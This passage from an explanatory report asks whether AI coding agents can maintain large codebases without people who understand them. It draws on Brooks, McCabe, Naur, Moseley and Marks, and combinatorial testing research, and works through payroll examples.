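# Can AI manage software complexity without people who understand the system?

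## What is software complexity, and what does it mean to understand a system?

Software complexity is the difficulty that a program's size, structure and internal connections create for anyone who has to understand, test or change it. Programmers have tried to limit it for more than half a century, because complicated programs fail in ways their makers did not foresee and become slow and expensive to change. Since 2025, AI systems have written most of the new code at some companies, and engineers disagree about whether people still need to understand that code. Some compare AI to a compiler, the program that translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run, because software works even though hardly anyone reads the compiler's output. Others reply that complexity hampers any maintainer, human or machine, and that someone must still know how the system works.

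### Codebases, agents and tests

Source code is the text programmers write in a language such as Python or Java. A codebase is all the source code of one software system, along with its tests and configuration. CodeWisdom's *Awe and Harness* (2026), an essay from a software research team at Fudan University in Shanghai, puts a typical personal project at hundreds to thousands of lines, and a large enterprise system at tens of millions, with hundreds of separately running services and dozens of teams. Experience with personal projects is a poor guide to large enterprise systems.

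A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands on its own to finish a programming task. It may write several hundred lines of code from a one-sentence request.

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and checks the answer. For example, a test of a payroll program might enter 45 hours at $20 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, and fail unless the answer is $950. Tests exist largely to catch regressions, meaning behaviour that worked until a later change broke it. Teams rerun the whole collection after a change when practical. CodeWisdom mention one enterprise where the full run took a week, and engineers who skipped it worried about damage somewhere they had not thought to look.

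Technical debt is future work caused by code that was quick to write and is hard to change. For example, a programmer who has to add a new tax rule by Friday might copy last year's calculation and edit the copy. The program works, but the next time the law changes, somebody has to find both versions.

### Essential and accidental complexity

The best-known division of software complexity comes from Fred Brooks (1986), who borrowed Aristotle's terms "essence" and "accident" in *No Silver Bullet*. Essential complexity comes from the problem the software must solve. Accidental complexity comes from tools, shortcuts or poor design, and a better design could remove it.

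Payroll software can have both essential and accidental complexity. Suppose a nurse works a night shift that spans the end of the tax year, under a union contract that pays more for the hours after midnight. The software needs a rule for which hours are taxed in which year, whatever programming language it uses, so this complexity is essential. Now suppose six programmers each copied the overtime rate into a different file. The difficulty of keeping the copies consistent is accidental, because storing the rate in one place would remove it without changing anyone's pay.

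Brooks used "accident" more narrowly than most people do now. He mainly meant awkward languages, slow machines and the work of handling bits and registers. He reported a common estimate that high-level languages had raised productivity at least fivefold by removing much of that work. Later writers, including CodeWisdom, also count bad architecture and years of accumulated technical debt.

The line between essential and accidental complexity is less firm than the definitions suggest. Brooks counted even arbitrary outside demands, such as a tax office's absurd file format, as essential because redesigning the payroll software alone cannot remove them. Yet his own account of payroll shows that essential complexity can sometimes be removed. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer felt able to spend another $250,000 on a payroll program that fitted the company's habits. Buyers of $50,000 office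 machines in the 1980s could not afford custom programs, so they changed their payroll procedures to suit a standard package. The intricate requirements had been essential only as long as nobody was willing to give them up. Giving them up takes authority over how the company pays people, which a programmer, human or machine, does not usually have.

Brooks used this distinction to estimate a limit on productivity gains. If accidental work makes up a share *a* of all effort, removing all of it speeds the job up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). The job goes twice as fast if *a* is one half, but a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths. Brooks wrote that the hard thing about building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it," and he doubted that accidental work made up anywhere near that much of the effort. He therefore predicted that no single development, including the artificial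 intelligence of the 1980s, would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

*Complexity is the ceiling*, an engineer's essay in The Next Web, applies the argument to AI coding assistants. It describes them as the most effective attack on accidental complexity so far, but holds that the essential complexity remains. The first claim seems right, but the second is doubtful in principle. A high-level language helps programmers express a design they already have. An agent given a one-line request also chooses the data structures, divides the program into parts and fills in rules that the request left out, and Brooks counted that kind of work as essential. Agents may do it badly, but his arithmetic cannot show that they do, because it applies only to tools that leave the design to somebody else.

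### Counting paths through a program

Brooks's distinction has no unit of measurement. Cyclomatic complexity, the most familiar measure in the field, is older and much narrower. *A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) proposed it as a count of the linearly independent paths through a function, which is a named block of code that does one job.

Consider a payroll function that starts from basic pay and then makes three independent checks. If the employee worked more than 40 hours, it adds an overtime premium. If the employee belongs to the pension scheme, it subtracts a contribution. If the employee owes the company money, it subtracts an instalment. To apply McCabe's method, draw a dot for each block of code and an arrow for each possible move from one block to the next. Three checks, three actions and an end point make seven dots. Each check has two arrows leaving it and each action has one,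 which makes nine arrows. For a single function the formula is

*v* = *e* − *n* + 2,

where *e* is the number of arrows and *n* the number of dots. Here 9 − 7 + 2 = 4. McCabe also proved a shortcut for simple code: count the decisions and add one.

The same function has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete routes, because each of the three checks can go two ways regardless of the others. The measure is only 4 because four routes are enough to build the rest: the one where no action runs, and the three where exactly one does. For example, the arrows of the route with both overtime and pension are those of the overtime-only route plus those of the pension-only route, minus those of the route where no action runs. A technical text from NIST, the US standards agency, calls such a collection a basis set, in the linear algebra sense.

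Four tests, one for each independent path, will run every line of the function but can miss faults on the other four of its eight routes. Suppose the law sets pension contributions on basic pay, but the code wrongly calculates them on pay including overtime. The overtime-only and pension-only tests both pass, because the fault appears only for an employee who has both. The gap between independent paths and possible routes grows quickly as checks are added. McCabe pointed out that 25 such checks in a row, which fit into 50 lines, allow up to 33.5 million routes, while the cyclomatic complexity is only 26.

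McCabe advised programmers to keep each function's complexity score at 10 or below, a ceiling he called "reasonable, but not magical", with an exception for long lists of alternative cases. His evidence was limited to 24 subroutines from a single real-time graphics project, whose members had picked them because they were troublesome. Scores ran as high as 64, and the ranking by complexity closely matched the members' own ranking by reliability.

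The measure also stays the same when a programmer adds a misleading name, a hidden dependence on another part of the codebase, or a hundred lines without a branch. Even tidying the code can make the scores hard to interpret. If a programmer moves the three payroll checks into three small functions, each scores 2, and the main function that calls them scores 1. The worst score falls from 4 to 2 and the total across functions rises from 4 to 7, but an employee's pay can still take any of the eight routes.

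### Complexity as the maintainer meets it

According to The Next Web's summary, John Ousterhout, a computer scientist at Stanford, defines complexity as anything about a system's structure that makes it hard to understand or modify. He lists three symptoms. The first is change amplification, where one small change forces edits in many places, as with the overtime rate in its six files. The second is cognitive load, the amount a programmer must keep in mind to change the code safely. For example, she cannot safely edit the pension rule without remembering that the loan calculation uses the same figure. The third is unknown unknowns. A yearly report to the tax office might also use that figure, for example, with nothing near the pension rule to indicate it.

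Unknown unknowns do the most harm because a programmer can't plan for them. She can see when a change requires six edits or imposes a heavy cognitive load, and allow for the extra work. But if she has never heard of the tax report, she will introduce a regression and finish the job believing she has been careful.

Complexity also builds up over time. From the late 1960s Manny Lehman studied how IBM's large systems grew from release to release, and he later formulated what he called laws of software evolution. One holds that a program in real use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. Another holds that its complexity increases as it changes, unless somebody works to maintain or reduce it. These laws are generalisations from observed systems, not theorems. "All successful software gets changed", Brooks wrote, because users who like a program push it beyond its original purpose,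 and because it outlives the machines it first ran on. The person making each change has a deadline and knows only part of the system, so a local patch is usually the easiest thing that works. After a decade or more, CodeWisdom observe, companies own code that "looks unreasonable but breaks if touched". They regard this technical debt as avoidable in theory but almost inevitable when time and understanding are limited.

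Under Lehman's law, a system's complexity increases as it evolves unless work is done to maintain or reduce it. AI agents could make that work so easy that teams finally do it, or they could add code faster than anyone tidies it.

### Three senses of understanding

People who say they understand a system may mean that they can predict what it will do, explain why it is built the way it is, or change it without breaking it. People often have one of these abilities without the others. An experienced payroll clerk may know that anyone hired on the 31st gets their first payment a month late, without ever having seen the code. The retired programmer who wrote that rule can explain it (the bank used to want the staff list by the 30th) but may be wrong about what the program does today, after ten years of other people's edits. A contractor who can neither predict what the program will do nor explain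 its design might still change the rule safely if the tests are good enough to expose every mistake.

That proviso is hard to meet, because tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought of checking. Brooks traced much of software's unreliability to the difficulty of listing, let alone understanding, all the states a program can be in, so prediction is always a matter of degree. Explanation is difficult for a different reason, which is that much of it is not in the code. The payroll code contains the cut-off on the 30th but need not mention the bank. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur used the term "the theory of the program" for the knowledge programmers carry in their heads about how a program works, why it is built that way and how it can be changed. When a team understands less than it needs to, some recent writers call the shortfall "cognitive debt".

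When an AI agent works on a system, both the model's understanding and the engineer's may matter. According to The Next Web, the model must understand the system well enough to change it correctly, and the engineer must understand both the system and the model's changes well enough to trust them. Anyone who takes the comparison between AI models and compilers seriously will accept the first requirement but reject the second.

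### How much code AI now writes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to *Anthropic admite* (iMasters, 2026), the share was in single digits when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and had passed 80% of the code entering production by May 2026.

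The volume of code has grown as well. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to the prospectus, the daily average per engineer for July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 level, though the two figures may not count code in the same way. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. They can't read code that much faster than they did in 2024, so much of it must get less human attention than code used to. Claude also does some of the reviewing.

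These numbers have limits. Montoro notes that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and does not disclose how much of Claude's code reaches production without people revising it. More code does not necessarily mean more useful software, and on Lehman's view it may just mean more to maintain. Writing the code is also different from deciding what to build. Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that Anthropic estimates Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

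The 90% figure also covers only Anthropic's code, and Anthropic sells the tool and uses it heavily. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months. Anthropic's own codebase had reached that level by September 2026, but the share may be far lower at a bank with forty-year-old payroll software.

This report's question therefore has two parts. The first is whether AI agents can keep changing a large codebase for years without breaking it or letting it decay until nobody can change it. The second is whether people must still understand the resulting system, and if so, whether they need to be able to predict what it does, explain why it is built that way, or change it themselves.

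## Is complexity itself the problem, or only the costs it causes?

Few people think software complexity is bad in itself. If a complex program always gave the right answer and never had to change, its owner would have no reason to simplify it. Engineers who argue about AI-written code disagree about why complexity causes problems, and therefore about whether a better maintainer could eliminate them.

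Call one position the cost view. It has four steps.

1. Complexity is bad only because of its costs, such as bugs, slow changes and code that people find confusing.
2. Those costs are high because human programmers read slowly, forget things and can keep only a little of a program in mind.
3. AI agents can do the same maintenance without those limits, or so cheaply that the limits stop mattering.
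4. Therefore, once agents do the maintenance, complexity stops mattering too.

The opposing position is the prediction view.

1. To change a system safely, a maintainer must predict what the change will do.
2. The number of situations to consider can grow much faster than the system itself, because its parts affect one another.
3. Every maintainer, human or machine, has limited time and can consider only some of those situations.
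4. Therefore complexity limits what any maintainer can predict, and the costs return in another form, such as faults that nobody foresaw or a test run that takes a week.

Both sides can agree that complexity matters only because of its costs, but they disagree about whether those costs depend on who reads the code or on how its parts are connected.

### A language that only models read

In July 2026, Mark Seemann, who wrote the programming book *Code That Fits in Your Head*, applied the cost view to an extreme case on his blog, ploeh. He asked what would remain of the usual advice about good code if people no longer wrote or read code. Programmers keep functions short, names descriptive and cyclomatic complexity low for the sake of human readers. Apart from the machine code that processors run, programming languages exist for human readers too. Models might therefore eventually use a language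 designed for them alone, which Seemann named LLaMe.

A reader objected that nobody could train a model on LLaMe, because there would be no LLaMe code to learn from. Seemann conceded that this might be right and turned to Python, using duplicated code as his example. Duplication is bad, he wrote, because a human brain can't search a whole codebase for every copy. If a model can reliably find all the copies and change them in the same way, duplication may do no harm, and six copies of the overtime rate in a payroll program would be about as good as one.

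Seemann added that this might be "easier said than done", and Heath, a developer who teaches a course on technical debt, gives a reason. Agents looking for the place to make a change mostly search the text for words that seem relevant, so they can miss copies with unexpected names. A search might find "overtime_rate = 1.5" in one payroll file but miss another file that multiplies pay by three and divides it by two. Copies also diverge over time. Atomic Object's *Write Human Maintainable Code in the Age of AI Agents* describes a project with five similar features that all need the same change, although each works slightly differently.

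A better model could overcome the search problem by comparing what pieces of code do rather than their names. It would still have to decide whether the copies ought to match. Suppose five files calculate overtime at 1.5 times the normal rate and a sixth uses 1.6. The 1.6 could be a mistake, or it could be a higher rate that a union negotiated. If the code doesn't mention the union, searching it can't show which is true, and changing all six files to the same rate could underpay the union's members. If a programmer had stored the rate once, with a named exception for the union, the code would show that the difference was intentional.

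Seemann himself doubts the cost view, because he thinks models may have technical debt of their own. He points out that even machine code involves choices of structure, such as whether to reuse a register (a small storage slot in the processor) or use a second one. LLaMe would involve choices too, and some would make later changes harder or use more tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for. Human experience would not help models avoid the bad choices, because most of it is about coping with human limits. He says he doesn't know whether models will learn from their own failures within a few years, whether the problem will never appear, or whether it will persist in a form so far beyond human cognition that people can't troubleshoot it.

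That doubt damages the cost view. If some LLaMe code is harder than other LLaMe code for every model to change, complexity has costs even when no human reads the code. The thought experiment does support the narrower conclusion that the right rules depend on the reader. McCabe based his limit of 10 for a function's complexity on human programmers' difficulties, and the right limit for a model could be 5 or 500. Today's models do seem to share some human difficulties. In *Your AI Agent Has a Code Quality Problem*, Thomas reports a study in which models broke well-structured code less often than messy code.

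Maintenance might also disappear. In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Ayende raises the possibility of bypassing technical debt by asking a model to regenerate the whole system whenever it needs a new feature. Regeneration could remove accidental complexity, such as the six copies of the overtime rate. But it would not reduce the number of rules a payroll has to follow, and it could drop behaviour that employees rely on but nobody wrote down.

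### Understanding as something to borrow

Seemann's experiment removes people from the work, while Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, keeps them and asks how much they need to know. He thinks the word "debt" prejudices the discussion and prefers "leverage", the finance term for borrowing that increases both gains and losses. A mortgage, for example, lets a family buy a house decades before it could pay cash. In his view, a start-up that hasn't yet found a product people will buy should want technical debt, because speed may decide whether the company survives. He would judge cognitive debt the same way, by weighing what a team gains from shipping code it doesn't fully understand against what it risks.

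Haldar also argues that programmers have always needed to forget. Abstraction, which means using something through a simple description while ignoring how it works inside, is "a license to forget". A driver can drive without thinking about the engine, and nobody writing a phone app keeps the operating system and the processor's circuits in mind. He concludes that it is sensible to ask programmers to understand the right layer, in as much detail as the decision at hand requires.

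The leverage argument works best for short-lived software. If the start-up's product fails, the company deletes the code and never repays the debt. An employer can't avoid its payroll in the same way. The mortgage comparison is also imperfect, because a borrower knows the sum and the interest rate, while a team seldom knows how much of its system it doesn't understand. The dependencies it doesn't know about are the most likely to cause harm. If nobody can estimate that risk, the team hasn't taken on leverage deliberately.

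Whether people can safely forget how a part works depends on how well its designer separated it from the rest of the system, which is a fact about structure. A driver can safely forget the engine because the pedal does the same thing whatever happens under the bonnet. But if switching on pension deductions in the payroll program also changes how it calculates loan repayments, a programmer who has forgotten the details will wrongly predict the effect of that change. Haldar himself accepts that losing the theory of a system is dangerous, and that people can't yet forget the details of most agent-written code.

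### How the number of cases grows

In *Out of the Tar Pit* (2006), Moseley and Marks made the best-known modern case for the prediction view, long before coding agents existed. They regarded complexity as the root cause of most software problems, because people can't avoid unreliability, delays or security holes in a system they don't understand. Unlike Brooks, they thought much of the remaining complexity was accidental. They mainly blamed state, meaning anything a program remembers that can change while it runs. When restarting a program fixes it, the program had got into a state its makers hadn't allowed for, and the restart put it back into one where it worked.

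"Out of the Tar Pit" argues that state, the information a program remembers as it runs, makes it harder to understand a system in either of the two usual ways, testing it from the outside or reasoning informally about its code. A test run in one state gives no assurance about any other state, and each extra bit, a value that is either on or off, doubles the number of possible states. A programmer reasoning about the code has to consider the same growing number of cases. Even a function that remembers nothing becomes hard to predict if it calls one that does, directly or indirectly.

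In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu argues that ranking informal reasoning above testing, as this argument does, is mistaken and "actively harmful". He may be right, especially for agents that can run thousands of tests while a person is still reading. But the doubling affects both testing and informal reasoning, so the prediction view doesn't depend on the ranking.

The definition of complexity is a bigger weakness. Moseley and Marks used the word to mean whatever makes large systems hard to understand, which depends on who is trying to understand them. A defender of the cost view could reply that a system AI understands easily is, by that definition, no longer complex. Normand, in *My response to Out of the Tar Pit*, questions whether complexity is synonymous with "hard to understand" and looks for a more objective definition. Counting the cases a system can present is one way to get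 a measure that doesn't depend on the reader.

A payroll program might have 20 on/off settings, such as weekly pay, pension deductions and a night premium. If they can all affect one another, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations to consider. If a programmer divides the settings into two groups of 10 so that neither group can affect the other, each group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, for a total of 2,048. The maintainer then has 512 times fewer cases to think about, although the customer still has the same 20 settings.

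A faster reader, by contrast, only reduces the work by a constant factor. One who works 1,024 times faster can deal with exactly ten more interacting settings in the same time, because each new setting doubles the work. Dividing the program slows the growth of the work, so ten more settings form a third group and add only 1,024 cases. With *n* settings, there are 2ⁿ cases if they all interact and (*n*/10) × 2¹⁰ if they are in isolated groups of ten. For 40 settings, that is more than a trillion cases compared with 4,096.

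The groups have to be separate, however. If one setting in the first group has a hidden effect on the second, the second group's behaviour depends on 11 settings and the total number of cases rises to 3,072. That is still a small number, but a maintainer who doesn't know about the link won't check the extra 1,024 cases.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) described a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show "their absence". Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, notes exceptions, such as a function with few enough possible inputs to try every one.

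Dijkstra's circuit has since become such an exception. At a billion multiplications a second, one processor could try every pair of numbers in about 208 days, and a thousand processors could do it in five hours. But ordinary processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, which are 37 bits longer than those in Dijkstra's circuit, and the added length has more than cancelled the gain in speed. These numbers form 2¹²⁸ pairs, and testing them all at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years.

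### Most known faults need only a few conditions

The number of possible combinations may be far larger than the number that matter. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. For each failure, they counted the conditions that had to hold at once to trigger it. For example, a microwave oven failure that occurs only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes requires two conditions.

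Most of the failures studied depended on only one or two conditions. Among US recalls of medical devices over 15 years, 109 reports had enough detail to analyse. Testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws in those reports, and none needed more than four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions explained more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

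These results matter because one test can cover many small groups of settings at once. Ten on/off settings form 120 groups of three, each with eight possible arrangements, for 960 in all. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) covers all 960 with 13 tests, whereas testing every full combination would take 1,024. With 34 settings there are 17 billion combinations, but Kuhn reports in *Combinatorial Testing* that 33 tests cover every group of three and 85 cover every group of four. For a fixed group size, the number of tests needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of settings. Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) report in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* that this method finds nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

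If every fault in the payroll program can be triggered by four settings or fewer, a tester can ignore almost all of the million combinations. This is a strong argument against treating the number of combinations as decisive. But Kuhn and colleagues describe several limits to this approach. Nobody knows in advance the largest number of conditions needed to trigger a fault. The method works less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events, and testers have to group the values of inputs such as salaries, which can be any of thousands of amounts. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that there is "no guarantee of finding all defects".

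The data may also be biased towards simple faults. The researchers left out 233 of the 342 medical recalls because the reports lacked detail, and a failure that needs many conditions is harder to reproduce and describe. Kuhn notes that another dataset in the NIST collection, from a program called TCAS, used errors that researchers had planted.

A fault can also be hard to foresee even when few conditions trigger it. The Ariane 5 rocket disaster of 1996 needed only one, a horizontal speed greater than that of the earlier Ariane 4. A single test at the right speed could have exposed the fault, but somebody had to realise that speed mattered. Testers also need to know the correct result of every test. A tool can choose the 85 tests, but it can't work out how much each employee is legally owed.

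Old failure data may not apply to AI-written code, though this is conjecture. People wrote the software in the 2004 comparison, and people who can keep only a few things in mind probably write programs in which only a few things interact. The pattern may therefore partly result from the human limits that agents are supposed to escape. An agent that doesn't keep the parts of a program separate might write code in which eight or nine settings interact, and tests of every group of four could then miss many of the faults.

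Another reply to the prediction view is that a maintainer can analyse code without listing every case. Dijkstra made this point himself when he named mathematical induction and abstraction, alongside enumeration, as aids to understanding a program. Induction deals with loops, the parts of a program that repeat. If a property holds before the loop starts, and each pass preserves it, then it holds after any number of passes, so the maintainer doesn't need to examine every pass individually.

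A similar shortcut works for the payroll settings if each one adds or subtracts its own amount, calculated from basic pay alone. The maintainer can check the 20 amounts one at a time and then know the total for all 1,048,576 combinations. If the pension amount depends on pay after overtime, she has to study those two settings together. If every amount depends on every other, the shortcut no longer works. The analysis is quick because the structure is good. This fits Dijkstra's conclusion that how far anyone can establish a program's correctness depends critically on its internal structure.

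The prediction view therefore needs a more careful second step. A system's size limits its maintainer far less than the number of parts that depend on one another in ways she can't summarise. A capable model might also find order in code that looks tangled to a person. Good structure would then still be valuable, but it would not have to be readable to people.

### Which costs would a better reader remove?

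Some costs of complexity fall as the reader improves, and others hardly change.

| Cost | What it mainly depends on | What a faster, more thorough reader changes |
|---|---|---|
| Following a very long function | The reader | Removes most of the cost |
| Making sense of obscure names | The reader | Reduces the cost |
| Finding every copy of a rule | The reader, if the copies are alike | Removes most of the cost |
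| Making one change in many places | The structure | Makes each edit cheaper, but not the number smaller |
| Checking parts that affect one another | The structure | Divides the work by a constant |
| Rerunning the tests | The structure and the computing power | Nothing |
| Knowing why a rule exists | Whether anybody recorded the reason | Nothing, if nobody did |

AI agents also have their own limits when reading code. Heath points out that an agent can take in only so much text at once, that its work tends to get worse as a session goes on, and that it starts each new session without what it learned in the last one. Better models may ease all three limits. Until then, keeping the code for each job in one place reduces how much an agent has to read, much as it does for a person.

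The cost view also tends to count only the time and money maintainers spend. An agent might repair a payroll fault in five minutes for a few dollars, but the repair won't undo a nurse's bounced rent payment. Cheap repairs matter most where mistakes are easy to notice and undo. In a hospital or a bank's overnight payments, preventing faults, which requires predicting them, is worth more than repairing them cheaply.

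So the cost view's second step is true of only part of the list. If people stop reading the code, rules that exist only for human readers become unnecessary, but rules that keep parts from affecting one another still have a purpose.

### Does cheap code invite more complexity?

Even if agents make complexity easier to handle, people may respond by creating more of it. Dijkstra saw this happen with hardware. Computers became about a thousand times more powerful in ten to fifteen years, and people used the power to attempt bigger problems. He wrote that the size and sophistication of the programs they wanted had "exploded" and that programmers' ability had not kept pace.

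Cheap code could have the same effect by letting companies keep more of their requirements. In the 1980s, Brooks's payroll buyers gave up their special rules because custom software cost too much. If an agent can write a custom payroll in an afternoon, a company has less reason to give up its rules, and each rule it keeps adds a setting that may interact with the others. The extra complexity would be essential in Brooks's sense, so tidier code would not remove it.

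James Shore, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that if a team doubles its output while the cost of maintaining each piece stays the same, its total maintenance cost doubles. To keep the total from rising, the team must halve the cost per piece. According to Anthropic's prospectus, daily code per engineer in July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level, so by this reasoning each piece would have to cost less than a forty-fifth as much to maintain.

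Maintenance work accumulates. Suppose the code a team writes in its first year takes a tenth of the team's time to maintain in every later year. Ten batches of that size would take all the team's time, so it can never support more than ten. Writing code twice as fast would make the team approach that limit sooner but wouldn't raise it. Halving the time needed to maintain each batch would raise the limit to twenty.

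This argument rests on arithmetic rather than measurement, and it assumes the team keeps everything it writes. An owner can also pay for more agents more easily than hire more engineers. But somebody still has to decide what the software should do, and a bigger computing budget doesn't give that person more hours.

Dijkstra's formula for reliability leads to a similar requirement. If a program has *N* parts and each has a chance *p* of being correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is about *p*ᴺ. With 1,000 parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that chance is about 37%. With 10,000 such parts, it is below 0.005%. To get back to 37%, programmers must reduce each part's chance of being wrong from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. Real programs are often useful despite their faults, and faults don't occur independently, so the exact figures mean little. But a program ten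 times larger still needs much more reliable parts to be as trustworthy as before.

AI agents could also make software simpler by doing tedious edits. Moseley and Marks recommended functional programming, a style that avoids hidden state by passing every value openly from one function to the next. But they admitted that when a function needs a new piece of information, a programmer may have to edit every function that calls it, whereas hidden state lets her skip those edits. An agent can easily make 200 such edits, which removes much of the reason for using hidden state.

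Agents could help apply the other advice in *Out of the Tar Pit* too. As Colyer (2015) summarises it, programmers should avoid accidental state where they can and separate any that remains from the system's essential logic. The system should then still give correct answers, if slowly, without the parts that exist only for speed. For example, a payroll program might store each employee's running total for the year to save time. An agent could delete the stored totals, recalculate them from the payslips and check that every answer stays the same.

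Whether agents do this work depends largely on what people ask for. Heath says an agent told to fix a bug will find some way to do so but usually won't propose a better strategy unless instructed to, so he suggests asking for a round of clean-up after each task. Willison wrote in February 2026 that new code had become almost free, while good code still cost significantly more. Companies will be tempted to save the difference, because customers ask for features such as a night-shift option and almost never for fewer hidden dependencies.

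## Did people ever fully understand large systems?

Before coding agents, a company could neglect the hidden dependencies in its software as long as some engineer remembered where they were. Large systems only partly met that condition, and programmers have argued for decades about how much this matters. People who insist that someone must still understand AI-written systems assume that such an engineer usually existed.

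### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) made the best-known case for understanding. He argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and that the program text is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

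According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a payroll program can do three things that go beyond what any document records. She can explain which part of real life each piece of code deals with, and what the program rightly ignores. She can explain why each piece is written as it is. She can also fit in a new demand by seeing how it resembles something the program already does. If the company starts paying extra for public holidays, for example, she may see that this can be handled as another night premium and add one line, where someone without the theory would build a new mechanism.

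A student who has memorised Newton's laws doesn't have Newton's theory until she can see that they apply to both a pendulum and a planet. Naur thought nobody could write down rules for spotting resemblances like this, any more than for recognising a face or the taste of a wine. Documents therefore always leave something out, and a newcomer has to learn it by working alongside people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns an instrument.

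His main evidence was a compiler. Group A wrote it, and group B wanted to adapt it to an extended language and a different computer. Group B received the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and group A's personal advice. Group A reviewed group B's designs and found that several major ones ignored facilities the compiler already had and relied on patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A saw the problems instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it "entirely ineffective".

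This story is weaker evidence for Naur's view than he thought. The documents discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked. Group B may have lacked the insight to see where that information applied, as Naur believed, or may not have absorbed so much documentation. His second case has the same weakness. Programmers who had worked for years on a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories could easily solve problems that others could not, even though the others had its documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff on using it. This shows the value of experience, but it doesn't show that people who were better at reading the documentation would also have failed.

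Naur concluded that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone. He advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than reviving the old program.

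### Rewriting and reviving

In July 2026 the software engineer Sean Goedecke called this advice "dead wrong" for large companies. His *In defense of not understanding your codebase* gives two reasons. The first is that a large system with users contains thousands of odd cases, too many for even its own team to reproduce from scratch. The second is that successful rewrites replace one small piece at a time, which means changing the old system. Engineers also regularly revive abandoned codebases. Goedecke has done it by following one process from end to end and branching out from there with careful changes.

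*My comment on There's No Limit to How Bad Code Can Get* (Willison, 2026) describes another obstacle to rewriting. The business still needs changes to the old system while the new team works, and the people making those changes have little reason to do more than the minimum on code they expect to be replaced.

Some of the disagreement is about size. Goedecke finds it plausible that rewriting 100,000 or 200,000 lines of code is fairly straightforward. GCC, a widely used compiler, grew from about 100,000 lines in 1987 to more than 14 million in 2015.

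Goedecke argues more broadly that in a large enough codebase "everyone operates with an incorrect theory of the program", because no person or team can keep it all in mind. His earlier essay, *Nobody knows how large software products work*, gives examples. At some technology companies nobody can say offhand whether a certain kind of customer may use a certain feature, or even how many price plans there are. He blames features that affect every other feature, such as translation or special controls for large organisations. Often nobody decided how two of these features should behave together, so their behaviour follows from a series of default choices, and the person documenting it is the first to discover it.

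Jani Hartikainen, another programmer, replied in August in *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (Hartikainen, 2026). He accepts that full rewrites are often impractical and that people can learn unfamiliar code. But he argues that an engineer who figures out an abandoned codebase has built a new theory rather than recovered the original, because the code doesn't record the thinking behind it. He suggests applying Naur's advice about rewriting to single modules.

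Hartikainen also disputes Goedecke's view that companies trade understanding for speed or legal compliance. He says a shortcut taken to meet a deadline is part of the theory, because programmers need to know it is there. Goedecke replied in an update to his post that a simple theory is valuable in itself and that every added complication sacrifices some of that simplicity. That seems right, since a theory with more exceptions is harder to keep in mind. Goedecke didn't address the point about recovery in his reply, although he notes in a footnote to the post that Ryle's account allows someone to learn a codebase purely by puzzling over it.

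The two men are mostly talking about different things when they discuss recovery. A maintainer needs a theory good enough for the next change, whether or not it matches the original. An engineer who inherits the payroll code can't learn from it that the bank once required the cut-off on the 30th, but she can ask the bank what it wants now. She is worse off when the lost reason was an old failure, because if she deletes an odd-looking check that somebody added after a crash, the crash may come back.

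Hartikainen wonders whether a theory that lacks detail is incorrect or only incomplete. The difference matters because an engineer won't think to check code that she wrongly believes she understands.

### Changing one part without knowing the rest

Programmers have also deliberately designed programs so that people can work on them with only partial understanding. Local reasoning means working out the effect of a change from one part of a program, without knowing how the rest works inside. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, explained how to make local reasoning possible. He divided a program into modules, each the responsibility of one person or group. A module's interface is the part that other modules may use.

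His example was a program that builds an index. It takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and repeatedly moves the first word of each to the end. It then prints every version in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title under any of its words. The conventional design has one module for each step, and all the modules work directly on the same stored text, packed four characters to a unit of memory. If a programmer changes the packing, she has to change every module.

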